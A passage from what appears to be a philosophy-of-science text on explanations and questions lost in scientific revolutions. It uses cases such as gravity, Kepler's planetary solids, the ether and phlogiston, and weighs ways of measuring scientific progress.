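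The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger applied the idea to why-questions in 1966. "Why do all swans have white feathers?" has no true answer, because some swans are black. Bromberger also held that a why-question is about an exception to a general rule. If the rule is that gases do not expand, we explain why one sample expanded by naming the exception that applied, such as a rise in temperature at constant pressure. On this account, a question about something that really happened can still lack a true answer if people are wrong about the rule and its exceptions.

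The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the fullest treatment, in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* and the chapter that follows it in his book *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that the same words can express several why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "Why the apple rather than the pear?" or "Why did he eat it rather than refuse it?" The kind of reason requested can also vary. Blood circulates because the heart pumps it, but also to carry oxygen to the tissues. A why-question therefore presupposes that the thing happened, that the alternatives did not, and that at least one reason of the requested kind exists.

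Most disputes about dropped questions are about whether there is a reason to find. Van Fraassen compares two examples. Only a few patients with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, and doctors cannot say why those patients do and others do not. Physicists cannot say why a uranium atom decays at one moment and not later. The questions have the same form, but doctors hope to answer theirs, whereas physicists who think quantum theory is complete reject theirs. Van Fraassen groups Kuhn's examples of gravity, chemical qualities and the ether with the uranium atom, and concludes that nobody can work out in advance which questions are legitimate.

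Sintonen, in *Explanation*, makes a distinction that helps here. A theory entitles the scientists who hold it to treat some questions as both sound, meaning that their presuppositions are true, and motivated, meaning that they are worth the effort. A community that loses interest in a question has stopped being motivated to answer it, but the question may still be sound. It dissolves only if someone shows that it is unsound. This suggests a test:

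1. State the question and its presuppositions, including the kind of reason it asks for.
2. Find out whether anyone has shown a presupposition to be false. A change of interest, method or funding does not count.
3. If a presupposition is false, remove it and see whether a question remains.
4. If a question remains, look for people who kept working on it, in the same field or another.

The test applies only to dropped questions. When scientists keep a question but give up their answer, as physicists did with the factor of one-third in the theory of susceptibilities, we have to find out whether the old answer was right.

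### What keeps a moving body moving?

Aristotle's followers asked what keeps an arrow moving after it leaves the bowstring. They held that a body moves in this way only while something moves it, and Aristotle had suggested that the surrounding air pushes the arrow along. In the fourteenth century, the Paris philosopher Jean Buridan found examples that this could not explain. A grindstone keeps turning after the hand lets go, although it stays in place and leaves no gap for air to rush into. Sailors on a coasting boat feel the air against them from the front, not from behind. Buridan was still answering Aristotle's question, but he had a better answer, which was that the thrower gives a body an "impetus" that increases with its speed and its quantity of matter.

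The question is about something real, since arrows do fly on, but it falsely presupposes that something must be keeping them going. Galileo gave the best evidence against this in 1632, when he pointed out that people in a closed cabin cannot tell whether their ship is at rest or sailing steadily. Water dripping from a bottle falls straight into the jar below in either case. A cup on an airliner's table is at rest for the passengers but moves at 900 kilometres per hour for someone on the ground. If steady motion needed a cause, the cup would need one as seen from the ground but not as seen from the next seat. No experiment in the cabin would support an Aristotelian who insisted that only the ground is really at rest.

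In Newton's physics, a body keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it. The arrow's steady flight is no longer an exception, and physicists instead have to explain why it slows down.

Aristotle's search for a mover rested on a mistake, but it was sound to ask why the law of inertia is true. A critic could object that Newton merely refused to answer Aristotle, as his followers later refused to answer questions about gravity. Van Fraassen does list the question of why a body free of forces keeps its velocity among the requests that scientists reject. But that question is about why the law is true, which Galileo's ship does not explain, and Newton's followers could only reply that inertia was a basic law. From 1927 onwards, Einstein and others gave a partial answer. They showed that the field equation of general relativity already requires a small free body to follow the straightest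 path through spacetime, so physicists no longer have to assume this separately.

### Why are there six planets?

In 1596 Johannes Kepler, a mathematics teacher in Graz, asked why there are exactly six planets and why they are at their particular distances from the Sun. Six planets have five gaps between them, and geometers had known since antiquity that there are exactly five regular solids, whose faces are identical regular polygons. Kepler proposed that God had used one solid to space each pair of neighbouring planets. A sphere around the solid carries the outer planet, and a sphere that just fits inside the solid carries the inner one.

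Each solid fixes the ratio between the radii of its inner and outer spheres. A cube with sides of length 2 has an inner sphere of radius 1 and an outer sphere of radius √3, so the ratio is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Because a planet's distance from the Sun varies, Kepler gave the spheres some thickness. A fair test therefore compares the solid's ratio with the inner planet's greatest distance divided by the outer planet's least.

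| Gap | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Ratio from modern orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | Cube | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Jupiter to Mars | Tetrahedron | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Mars to Earth | Dodecahedron | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Earth to Venus | Icosahedron | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Venus to Mercury | Octahedron | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The agreement is good for a scheme with no physics in it, but less impressive than it looks. Although Kepler gave geometrical reasons for his order of the solids, some order would have paired the tetrahedron with the widest gap whatever the distances had been. For Mercury, he also replaced the octahedron's inner sphere with a larger one, which raises the ratio to 0.71.

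Kepler wanted an explanation of the planets' distances from the Sun, but Newton declined to give one. Newton's laws allow a planet to orbit at any distance r if it has the right speed, which for a circular orbit is √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. The planets' actual distances must therefore come from how the solar system began.

Newton had not shown that Kepler was wrong to expect a rule, since there might have been a further law that Newton had not found. In 1781 William Herschel discovered a seventh planet, Uranus, and there is no sixth regular solid to fit the extra gap. The number of planets was therefore not six, but people could still ask why there were seven. Astronomers also had a newer rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Titius had noticed in 1766. In units of the Earth's distance, they are roughly 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ for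 Venus and the planets beyond it, with n = 0 for Venus and no known planet at n = 3. The rule gave 19.6 for Uranus, which is at 19.2, and 2.8 for n = 3, where Giuseppe Piazzi found the small body Ceres in 1801. It then failed for Neptune, which is at 30 and should have been at 39.

The strongest evidence came from planets around other stars. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found a giant planet that circles the star 51 Pegasi in about four days. The star TRAPPIST-1 has seven known planets, all of which would fit inside Mercury's orbit. Planetary systems differ so much that no general rule can fix the number of planets or their distances, so Kepler's question no longer arises in the form he gave it.

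The question also returned in part, because astronomers now ask how planetary systems form and why their planets are spaced as they are. One general answer is that planets that start too close together disturb one another until they collide or one escapes. The neighbouring planets of TRAPPIST-1 have orbital periods close to simple ratios such as 3:2, probably because they drifted inwards through a disc of gas and became locked in those ratios. In van Fraassen's terms, the topic is much the same, but the reason requested is now a history rather than a geometrical plan.

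Kepler's search for a plan behind the planets' distances also led to a lasting result, even though it rested on a false assumption. During that search he discovered the law relating the planets' periods to their distances, which Newton used to argue against vortices and for universal gravitation.

### What is the ether made of?

Nineteenth-century physicists had good reasons to think that light is a wave, and every wave they understood travelled through something. Experiments on polarized light showed that its vibrations are at right angles to its direction of travel. A gas cannot carry such waves through its interior, because it does not spring back when one layer slides past another. The ether therefore had to resemble an elastic solid, in which these waves travel at

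v = √(stiffness/density).

Transverse waves travel through steel at about 3.2 kilometres per second, and light is some 94,000 times faster. The ether's ratio of stiffness to density would have to be nearly 9 billion times that of steel, yet the planets move through space without noticeable resistance. George Stokes suggested in 1845 that the ether might behave like jelly or pitch, which spring back from a quick knock but give way to slow pressure. Solids also carry compression waves, but nobody could find any in light.

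If the ether fills space, the Earth must move through it, at about 30 kilometres per second if the ether is at rest relative to the Sun. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this motion by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along paths at right angles and bringing them back together. A round trip of length L each way should take slightly longer along the Earth's motion than across it, by

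Δt ≈ (L/c)(v²/c²).

Their paths were about 11 metres long, and v²/c² is 10⁻⁸. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees should have moved the pattern of light and dark bands by about 0.4 of a band's width. They found at most a twentieth of that shift.

George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz explained the result by proposing that bodies moving through the ether shrink in their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Lorentz developed this into a theory that made the same predictions as Einstein's 1905 theory, which did not need an ether. The experiments therefore rule out an ether whose wind can be detected, but not an undetectable one. Physicists in Maxwell's time wanted to know which mechanical medium carries light. There is now almost no reason to ask that question, because light behaves as relativity predicts and no known fact requires a medium.

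This may be inconsistent, because physicists still treat the electron paths in David Bohm's theory as an open possibility, though no experiment can detect them either. The difference is that Bohm's paths would explain why each electron lands where it does, which ordinary quantum mechanics leaves unexplained. But his theory seems to need a hidden state of absolute rest, so that distant particles can influence each other at a definite moment. If experiments ever favoured Bohm's theory, part of Lorentz's view would return, though without a substance to analyse.

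Kuhn thought that the ether question might be coming back. He noted that physicists no longer regard space as inert and uniform, and he wrote that "we may some day come to know what an electric displacement is." Einstein said in 1920 that one could call the space of general relativity an ether, as long as one did not think of it as having parts that move. Physicists do ask what properties empty space has, and that is a sound question, but it does not presuppose that space is made of a material.

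### Judging a question before its fate is known

Kuhn denied that any standard outside the paradigms could show the search for the cause of gravity to be illegitimate. Van Fraassen's theory explains why scientists find it hard to judge whether such a question is legitimate. He distinguishes a question that has a true answer from one that "arises" in a context. A why-question arises if what the community accepts implies that the thing happened and its alternatives did not, and leaves open at least one reason of the requested kind. The question of gravity's cause did not arise for a physicist in 1760 who thought gravity was innate, because he had ruled out a cause, but it did arise for Leonhard Euler, who rejected action at a distance. The community's verdict on the question followed from its theory, and it was wrong about Newton's version of the question.

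Two communities can nevertheless share evidence. Michelson believed in the ether and built his apparatus to measure the Earth's motion through it, so nobody could attribute his result to prejudice against it. A follower of Kepler could see Uranus through a telescope as well as anyone. The case against a presupposition is much stronger when its own supporters accept the result that contradicts it than when it conflicts only with the rival theory.

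The test can sometimes show that a question is sound without hindsight too. Lavoisier's followers had reasons to deny that metals share an ingredient, but no reason to deny that they share some other kind of cause, such as the way their matter is arranged. A chemist in 1800 could have seen that it was still sound to ask why metals are alike, even though nobody could answer the question.

However, agreement that a question has dissolved does not prove that it has. Many physicists of the 1930s relied on John von Neumann's faulty proof and thought it had dissolved the question of what causes an individual measurement result. That question is still unsettled. As Sintonen remarks about the uranium atom, whether the question has an answer depends on physics, and perhaps metaphysics, not on the logic of why-questions.

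### The six cases compared

In this table, "lost" covers both answers scientists gave up and sound questions they stopped pursuing. The history of AI has two rows because its questions had different outcomes. Dates are approximate where a community changed its mind slowly.

| Case | What the field gave up | Why | Did anyone notice? | Years until return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Search for its cause | Calculations succeeded without one | Yes, from the start | 165 (1750–1915) | Newton's question lost, Huygens's dissolved |
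| Metals | Explanation of their likeness, then the question | Chemists classed metals as simple substances | Yes, phlogiston's defenders | 111 (1789–1900) | Lost |
| Susceptibilities | The constant 1/3 | Quantum rules gave other values | Pauli reported it without concern | 5 (1921–1926) | Lost |
| Quantum events | Paths and causes between measurements | Bohr and Heisenberg argued that the questions had no meaning | Yes, Einstein and others | 25 (1927–1952) | Undecided, but local causes dissolved |
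| Mental images | Study of images | Laboratories could not settle their disagreements | Yes, Watson called it a postponement | 50 (1913–1960s) | Lost |
| Larger neural networks | Question of what they could do | No training method and little money | Yes, the remaining network researchers | 20 (mid-1960s–1986) | Relocated in part |
| Reasons for an AI system's answer | Readable record of the rules used | Networks performed better | Yes | Partial return so far | Lost, partly recovered |

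Some of these verdicts depend on disputes among historians. If Blumenthal is right about phlogiston, chemists lost the question about metals but not an answer to it. If Leahey is right about psychology, the neglect of mental images was not strictly a Kuhn loss. The verdict on local causes holds only under the usual assumptions of Bell's theorem.

In all seven rows, researchers gave up the question without having refuted its presuppositions or the old answer. Quantum mechanics is the closest to an exception, but von Neumann's proof came five years after the Solvay conference. Even Huygens's question about gravity dissolved only long after most physicists had lost interest in it. Scientists can therefore be right to drop a question before they have a good reason to think it unsound.

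In all but one of these cases, somebody noticed the loss and objected, or at least admitted the gap, so the usual assumption that people overlook what they have lost does not fit well here either. The exception is the constant in the theory of susceptibilities, where physicists still asked the question but could not tell that their new answer was worse. In most of the other cases, the people who noticed could not persuade their colleagues to care.

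### Four routes back

Later theories brought back lost answers about gravity, metals and susceptibilities, but none of the physicists had set out to repair the loss. Einstein wanted a theory of gravity that agreed with relativity, Paul Drude wanted to see what the newly discovered electron could explain, and Werner Heisenberg was working on the light that atoms emit. A field can do little to recover an answer this way except keep a record of what it lost, so that somebody recognizes the answer when it appears. Van Vleck recognized the one-third because he knew the classical theory.

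New ways of measuring reopened the study of mental images. They also reopened Kepler's question, which astronomers could not study as a general question about planetary systems until they could detect planets around other stars. Interpretability research is doing something similar for neural networks. New measurements are well suited to reviving questions that a community dropped for lack of a method. People can plan for such a revival, as Watson did when he predicted that the postponed problems would return.

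Persistent minorities mattered most in neural networks and in quantum mechanics, where Bohm's theory led Bell to his theorem. But persistence does not guarantee success. From Nicolas Fatio in 1690 to Lorentz in 1900, a few people in every generation tried to explain gravity by bombardment with corpuscles or waves, and Einstein used none of this work. Physicists in the majority probably saw Bell much as their predecessors had seen Georges-Louis Le Sage, one of the bombardment theorists.

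Questions have also returned from other fields. A physicist answered the chemists' question about metals, and David Rumelhart, who helped bring neural networks back into AI, was a psychologist. A question that moves to a neighbouring field is less likely to be lost than one that nobody studies, but the researchers who first asked it may be slow to hear of any progress. They may also have to learn the other field's methods to use the results, as chemists had to learn quantum mechanics.

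These routes overlap, and a case often needed more than one. The return of neural networks required both people who had kept working on them and a practical method for training hidden layers. The fastest recovery in the table, five years, is the one in which the question had survived. Physicists went on calculating the constant for each new version of quantum theory, so the right value could reappear in those calculations. Where researchers had dropped the question as well, it took between about 20 and 165 years to return. This is a plausible reason to worry more about dropped questions than about lost answers, but it rests on very few cases, and the 1920s were an unusually fast decade for physics.

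### The losses that never came back

Almost all the lost questions and explanations in the table have come back at least in part. Historians mostly recognize a loss by its return, as physicists did with the constant 1/3, so this pattern is not evidence that losses are usually temporary. Kuhn's argument that dropped questions had been legitimate also relied on the ones that had returned.

The effect could be strong. Suppose a science has lost 100 sound answers and questions, and 50 of them later return. If historians notice 90 per cent of those that return but only 10 per cent of those that don't, their list will contain 45 recovered losses and 5 permanent ones. It will look as though 90 per cent of losses are temporary, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so we can infer very little about the true share of recoveries from the observed one.

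The waiting times have a similar bias. Chemists have had more than two centuries to return to a question they dropped in 1789, but a field that dropped a question in 2000 has had only about 26 years. Any list of recoveries of recently dropped questions will therefore include only fast ones, because slower ones haven't happened yet.

A historian could reduce the bias by taking a textbook from before a revolution, listing every question it answers or leaves open, and tracing each one forward without first knowing which came back. This would find questions that returned, dissolved, or disappeared without a reason. For those that disappeared, the test can show that nobody has refuted their presuppositions, but not that they have answers, which a sceptic usually wants to know before spending years on one.

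## Whether gains and losses can be counted

Kuhn thought that the puzzles scientists solve through a revolution outweigh those they lose. To check this, one would have to list what each theory explains and compare the lists. Philosophers have tried both comparing everything that two theories imply and counting the problems that each has solved.

### Comparing what theories imply

Karl Popper held that a better theory has more content. For example, "It will rain tomorrow afternoon" has more content than "It will rain tomorrow", and is easier to refute. The natural way to define a theory's content is as the set of all statements that follow from it. Einstein's theory would then have more content than Newton's if every consequence of Newton's theory also followed from Einstein's, and Einstein's had further consequences.

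The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum refuted this idea in three articles in 1976. *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (Worrall 2003) sets out the argument. N follows from itself, so it belongs to C(N). But N contradicts E, so N cannot belong to C(E) if E is consistent. C(N) is therefore not contained in C(E), and the same reasoning shows that C(E) is not contained in C(N). The two theories also conflict over observations, since they predict slightly different orbits for Mercury. The argument also applies to Kuhn, who wrote in the opening paper of Lakatos and Musgrave's volume that he and Popper agreed that scientists replace an old theory with an incompatible one.

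Even the discovery of Neptune, which seems only to add to Newtonian astronomy, fails Popper's test. Astronomers had assumed that Uranus was the outermost planet, which implies that nobody will ever see one further out. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that there was a planet beyond it. To accept Neptune, astronomers had to give up that consequence of their earlier assumption.

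Popper also proposed a numerical measure, 1 − P(T), where P(T) is the theory's probability. Since he held that every universal theory has a probability of zero, all such theories get the same score of 1.

Counting answered questions works no better than counting consequences. Turning each consequence into a yes-or-no question gives one question per consequence, so Grünbaum's argument applies again. Other kinds of question raise their own problems. Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, recalls Grünbaum's point that the oxygen theory cannot answer questions about phlogiston and can only reject what they presuppose. For example, an oxygen chemist cannot say how much phlogiston a pound of charcoal contains. Worrall would count a flat denial as an answer, but he accepts that this leads back to the list of consequences.

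### Close replacements for old laws

Worrall still thinks that Newton's theory has more content than Galileo's law of falling bodies, and he offers a different reason. Galileo's law, G, says that a falling body has constant acceleration. According to Newton's theory, the acceleration is

a = GM/r²,

where G is now the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and r the distance from the Earth's centre. As the body falls, r shrinks and the acceleration grows, so Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law.

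The difference is tiny for any fall that Galileo could have studied. The Tower of Pisa is about 56 metres high and the Earth's radius is about 6,371 kilometres, so the acceleration at the top is about 1.8 parts in 100,000 lower than at the bottom. A stone dropped from the top takes about 3.4 seconds to land, and the weaker pull higher up delays it by about 25 millionths of a second. But at an altitude of 400 kilometres, the acceleration is more than 11 per cent lower than on the ground.

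Newton's theory thus implies a replacement law, G′, under which acceleration near the ground is very nearly constant. C(G′) is part of C(N), although C(G) is not. The relation holds in only one direction, because nobody can derive Newton's theory, or anything close to it, from Galileo's law.

Worrall treats the wave theory of light in a similar way. Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects, and they give about 4 per cent for light that strikes ordinary glass head-on. James Clerk Maxwell's theory yields the same equations but drops Fresnel's account of what vibrates, so the symbols stand for electric and magnetic fields instead of movements of the ether.

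This repair works well for laws that scientists can write as equations. It does not help with the phlogiston explanation of why metals are alike, because Lavoisier's chemistry had no close replacement for it. Worrall claims only that mature science, by which he means physics, accumulates in this way.

More content is also no use if it is wrong. Le Verrier explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. This gave astronomers something new to look for, as the prediction of Neptune had, but they never found it. Worrall concludes that Popper should have asked for more predictions that turn out to be correct.

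### Laudan's measure

The American philosopher Larry Laudan counted only successes that scientists already had. In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, he judged a theory by the empirical problems it solves, weighted by their importance, and subtracted its anomalies and its conceptual problems, also weighted:

effectiveness = solved problems − anomalies − conceptual problems.

An anomaly for a theory here is mainly an observation that a rival theory explains and the theory itself does not. A conceptual problem is a contradiction or obscurity within the theory, or a conflict with some other well-founded belief. Newton's theory of gravity had a conceptual problem in 1690 because it clashed with the belief that bodies act only by contact.

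In reply to critics, Laudan (1981) argued in *The Philosophy of Progress* that his measure avoids Popper's difficulties because scientists have checked only a finite number of a theory's infinitely many consequences, so its successes can be counted. He also dropped the requirement that a new theory keep every success of the old one, and asked only that it solve more of the important problems. On his account, a theory solves a problem if a description of the facts follows from it, whether or not the theory is true, so Ptolemy's astronomy solved the problem of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards.

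If the old theory explained something that the new one cannot, the measure counts this as an anomaly for the new theory. But it does so only while scientists still care about the question, because Laudan held that a fact poses a problem only if scientists think it needs explaining. Koertge pointed out that the oxygen chemists had little interest in the essence of metals, so on Laudan's account they "felt no loss" when they gave up phlogiston. Similarly, most phlogiston chemists did not think that the gain in weight during combustion needed explaining.

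Laudan's count would have missed the loss of the constant 1/3 in the susceptibility formula in 1921, because it does not distinguish good solutions from bad ones. With Pauli's constant and a smaller dipole moment, physicists could still derive the susceptibilities they had measured, so the problem remained solved, though in a worse way.

### One problem or four?

Suppose that an old theory solves problems a, b, c and d, and that its successor solves a, b, e, f and g. Scientists have lost two solutions and gained three, a net gain of one. But d may be a general question, such as why metals are alike, which could be split into why metals shine, bend, conduct electricity and conduct heat. If d counts as four problems, the old theory leads seven to five. Someone who thinks e is especially important can put the new theory ahead again, and a defender of the old theory can reply by giving more weight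 to c.

| Way of counting | Old theory | New theory |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each problem | 4 | 5 |
| d split into four questions | 7 | 5 |
| d split, e worth 4 points | 7 | 8 |
| d split, e worth 4 points, c worth 3 | 9 | 8 |

Laudan's deduction for anomalies does not help, because if each theory loses points for the problems that only the other solves, every lead in the table doubles but the same theory stays ahead in each case.

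Either side can raise its count by splitting one problem into several. A follower of Lavoisier could list the gain in weight of lead, tin and copper as three separate successes. Counting questions with the same answer as one problem would not solve this, because the theories disagree about which questions have the same answer. A phlogiston chemist attributed all four properties of metals to one cause. Modern physicists explain conduction and lustre by free electrons, but bending by layers of atoms slipping past one another.

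A more general difficulty is that the result depends on how the problems are weighted. Problems a and b cancel out, so the old theory leads only if c and d together matter more than e, f and g together. As long as each theory solves something that the other does not, one can choose weights that put either of them ahead. The new theory leads under every choice of positive weights only if it solves everything the old one did and something more, which means that there has been no Kuhn loss.

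But some weights are more reasonable than others. A physicist who preferred classical physics to the old quantum theory in 1921 would have had to think that dispersion and susceptibilities mattered more than the hydrogen spectrum and everything else that quantum theory had explained. Few physicists could have defended that. Assigning weights is useful because it shows what someone must believe to reach a given verdict.

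Laudan called his model a sketch and admitted that he lacked clear criteria for telling problems apart and for weighting them. He also meant it to describe how scientists actually choose theories, which leaves it open to historical counterexamples. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993) offers one from chemistry. Between 1840 and 1885, chemists preferred Justus von Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had one, that some acids contain no oxygen. Laudan could reply that this one problem outweighed the other three, but if he chooses the weights after seeing what the chemists did, his model no longer explains their choice.

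Laudan (1997) later proposed a more practical procedure in *How about Bust?*, though he was writing about failed predictions, not revolutions. He argued that scientists who replace a hypothesis should ask whether the new one can make the old one's other successful predictions and explanations. He also counted it against a theory if it failed to explain known facts in its field. After a revolution, this procedure would produce a list of losses instead of a total, and scientists could argue about each item. In 1921, it would have identified the constant 1/3 as a loss. It would be less reliable for dropped questions, because scientists who drop a question may also decide that it no longer belongs to their field.

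### Post's denial of serious loss

Nobody would need to weigh losses if successful theories never caused any that mattered. Heinz Post came closest to claiming this. His general correspondence principle requires a new theory to turn into the old one under the conditions in which the old one had passed its tests. Hartmann gives it as a formula,

S* = T(L|Q),

in which S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L the new theory, Q a condition that limits L to the old theory's territory, and T a translation between their vocabularies. In special relativity, for example, the kinetic energy of a body with rest mass m is

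½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c² + …).

When v is much smaller than c, relativistic kinetic energy reduces to the classical ½mv². At 30 kilometres per second, the Earth's speed round the Sun, the correction is less than one part in 100 million.

Post thought that the principle had held for three hundred years. One of his favourite examples was the periodic table, which the quantum revolution left unchanged. Many physicists still work by something like his rule. The cosmologist James Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, writes that a viable new theory must contain the old one as a limiting case, as the quantum theory of electromagnetism contains Maxwell's.

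Hans Radder objected that some equations of a new theory do not reduce to equations of the old one. The energy of a body at rest, E = mc², stays the same at low speeds and has no counterpart in Newton's mechanics. But this equation is a gain, so it does not count against the claim that physicists lost nothing.

The dispersion of light is a harder case for Post. Experiments had confirmed the classical frequencies well before 1913, but physicists lost them when they adopted Bohr's atom and recovered them only in the 1920s. Post could say that the old quantum theory was never an acceptable successor, since he advised throwing theories that break the principle into the "wastepaper basket". But physicists who followed this advice would have thrown out Bohr's atom, and both Kramers's formula and Heisenberg's mechanics grew out of work on it. The principle fits this history well as a long-term aim,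 but applying it at every step would have done damage.

Post recognized one exception to his principle, quantum mechanics, which he thought did not strictly reduce to classical mechanics. He kept the principle and concluded that quantum mechanics was incomplete. This response makes the principle very hard to refute, because any theory that violates it does not count as a proper successor.

The term "well-confirmed" poses a similar danger. Post could say that chemists had never properly confirmed the phlogiston explanation of metals, so losing it does not count. That may be right by modern standards, but Priestley's experiment with inflammable air was good evidence for the explanation by the standards of the 1780s. If people decide only after a revolution which parts of the old theory were well confirmed, they can always leave out the parts that did not survive. A fair test would list the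 well-confirmed parts beforehand, using the evidence available at the time.

Saunders, in *To What Physics Corresponds*, defends a more modest version. He limits it to dynamics, which for him includes the theory of motion, statics, field theory and mathematical astronomy, and to theories with a consistent mathematical form and many confirmed applications. This leaves out Descartes's vortices, phlogiston and psychology. He grants that one can always find some theorem or explanation that did not survive, and asks only whether the loss was significant. In his view, mathematical structures survive even when scientists change their minds about what the world contains.

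His example is the epicycle, the small circle whose centre travels round a larger one in ancient astronomy. In modern notation, a planet that moves in this way has the position

c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t),

with one term for each circle. Physicists still analyse periodic motion as a sum of such terms. The structure also has a direct meaning in Copernicus's system. The position of Mars as seen from the Earth is Mars's position relative to the Sun minus the Earth's, so one of Ptolemy's circles corresponds to the orbit of Mars and the other to the orbit of the Earth. Ptolemy made the small circle 0.658 times the size of the large one, and the Earth's orbit is 0.656 times the size of Mars's.

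Hartmann finds Saunders's defence "somewhat cheap", because Saunders treats the parts of theories that fail to correspond, including some laws, as insignificant. Saunders does give independent reasons, such as a structure's role in unifying physics. But calling a loss insignificant still means giving it a low weight, and someone who wanted to know what light waves are made of might weight it differently. Few of the losses in the earlier chapters fall within dynamics. Those in the old quantum theory do, and physicists had repaired them by 1926.

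### Problems, knowledge or understanding

Whether a loss counts as a step backwards also depends on what scientific progress is. The British philosopher Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge. One of his arguments against measures like Laudan's uses the medieval belief that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. A scholar who explained this with accepted theories would have solved a recognized problem, even though the belief is false. A later scholar who exposed the mistake would have reduced the number of solved problems. Bird's account has the more sensible result that only the second scholar made progress.

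On this view, chemists lost no knowledge when they gave up phlogiston, because nobody can know something false. Scurvy is a clearer case of lost knowledge. From 1795 the British navy issued lemon juice, which prevents the disease. In the 1860s it changed to lime juice, which contains much less vitamin C, and an Arctic expedition of 1875–76 suffered badly from scurvy. Many doctors came to doubt that juice was the remedy and blamed tainted meat. They still had an explanation of scurvy, so a count of solved problems might show no loss.

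The philosopher Finnur Dellsén proposed in 2016 that science progresses when scientists can correctly explain or predict more about the world. He calls this understanding, and it does not require enough evidence for knowledge. Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, was progress on this account even if the evidence for molecules was still too weak for anyone to know the explanation was right. Dellsén also argued that scientists can gain knowledge without making progress, for instance by collecting meaningless statistical correlations.

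Dellsén's account best describes what happened to the constant 1/3. Physicists in 1921 lacked the evidence to know that the classical value was right, so Bird could say that they lost no knowledge. But they could no longer correctly predict how strongly a molecule with a given dipole moment would respond to a field, which was a loss of understanding. On Dellsén's account, the loss in the case of the metals was small at most. The phlogiston chemists were right that metals resemble one another for a common reason, but wrong about what it was.

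All three accounts measure answers, so none directly counts the loss of a sound question that scientists drop before anyone has answered it. In a 2019 paper, Yafeng Shan argues that science progresses when scientists propose more useful problems as well as solutions to them. On this account, giving up a useful problem can be a loss even if nobody had solved it, though someone still has to judge which problems are useful.

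More recent work has not produced agreement. Bird defended the knowledge account at length in a 2022 book. In 2023 Dellsén argued that progress depends on what science makes possible for the people who use its results, whether or not they are scientists. On this view, an old result that remains in libraries is lost only to the extent that the people who need it cannot find or understand it. Also in 2023, Darrell Rowbottom doubted that there is any objective fact about what scientific progress is. If he is right, scientists cannot use a better definition of progress to settle how much a lost explanation should count against a new theory, although they can still agree that they have lost the explanation.

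## Whether rival research programmes protect against loss

Scientists in the middle of a revolution often cannot tell how much they are losing, so some philosophers recommend keeping a few researchers at work on the rival theory. They would keep studying the old questions and could take over if the majority turned out to be wrong. The drawback is that these researchers are not helping to develop the theory that looks best.

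### Evidence that only a rival reveals

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend discussed science in Berkeley in 1960 and 1961 without reaching agreement. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, a 1970 criticism of Kuhn, Feyerabend argued that science needs two principles. One, the principle of tenacity, allows scientists to keep a promising theory even when some evidence contradicts it, because theories can improve and experiments can mislead. When D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment, for example, his results seemed to contradict relativity, and physicists needed about 25 years to explain them satisfactorily.

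But if scientists may keep a theory despite the evidence, evidence alone can never force them to abandon it. Feyerabend therefore added a principle of proliferation, under which scientists should develop alternatives even to successful theories. A good alternative makes the old theory's difficulties stand out and offers a way to solve them.

His best example is Brownian motion. The original second law of thermodynamics says that nothing can keep drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turning it into motion, but a speck in water does this. Robert Brown described the motion in 1827, but to refute the law with it directly, an experimenter would have had to show that the water lost heat each time the speck sped up, and the amounts are far too small for any thermometer to measure.

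The rival kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, gave physicists something else to measure. Einstein calculated in 1905 that a speck of radius a should drift in time t by a distance x whose average square is

average of x² = kTt/(3πηa),

where η is the liquid's viscosity. For a speck a thousandth of a millimetre across in water, he predicted about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. Jean Perrin's measurements soon agreed with the theory. A few physicists had suspected before 1905 that Brownian motion violated the second law, but they already knew the kinetic theory, which supports Feyerabend's point.

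Kuhn had written that scientists cannot refute a theory without an alternative. Feyerabend asked where the alternatives would come from if everyone in a field worked on one paradigm. He recalled that Kuhn had criticized David Bohm for disturbing the uniformity of quantum theory. That example does not help Kuhn's case, since Bohm's work led John Bell to his theorem.

### What concentration makes possible

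Kuhn preferred a single paradigm because, as he wrote in a passage that Feyerabend quotes, nature is "vastly too complex to be explored even approximately at random". With a shared theory, researchers know which measurements are worth making and what results to expect. Because their expectations are exact, they notice small failures, so their commitment to a paradigm eventually exposes the anomalies that overthrow it.

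Astronomers needed long concentration on one theory to find the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and a rival theory to interpret it. The orbit's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 seconds of arc (about one-eightieth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers could find such a small discrepancy only because they had spent generations calculating how the planets pull on one another. They searched for an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it, but the search failed. It took Einstein's theory to show that Newton's law was at fault.

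Kuhn and Feyerabend were partly talking about different things, since researchers in one laboratory can commit themselves to one theory while those in the laboratory next door commit themselves to another. Feyerabend argued that nineteenth-century physics worked this way, with mechanics, the theory of heat and electrodynamics developing side by side until the conflicts between them led to the overthrow of classical physics. Each of those approaches had enough supporters to do detailed work, but a small field may not have enough people for even two.

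### Did chemists give up phlogiston too soon?

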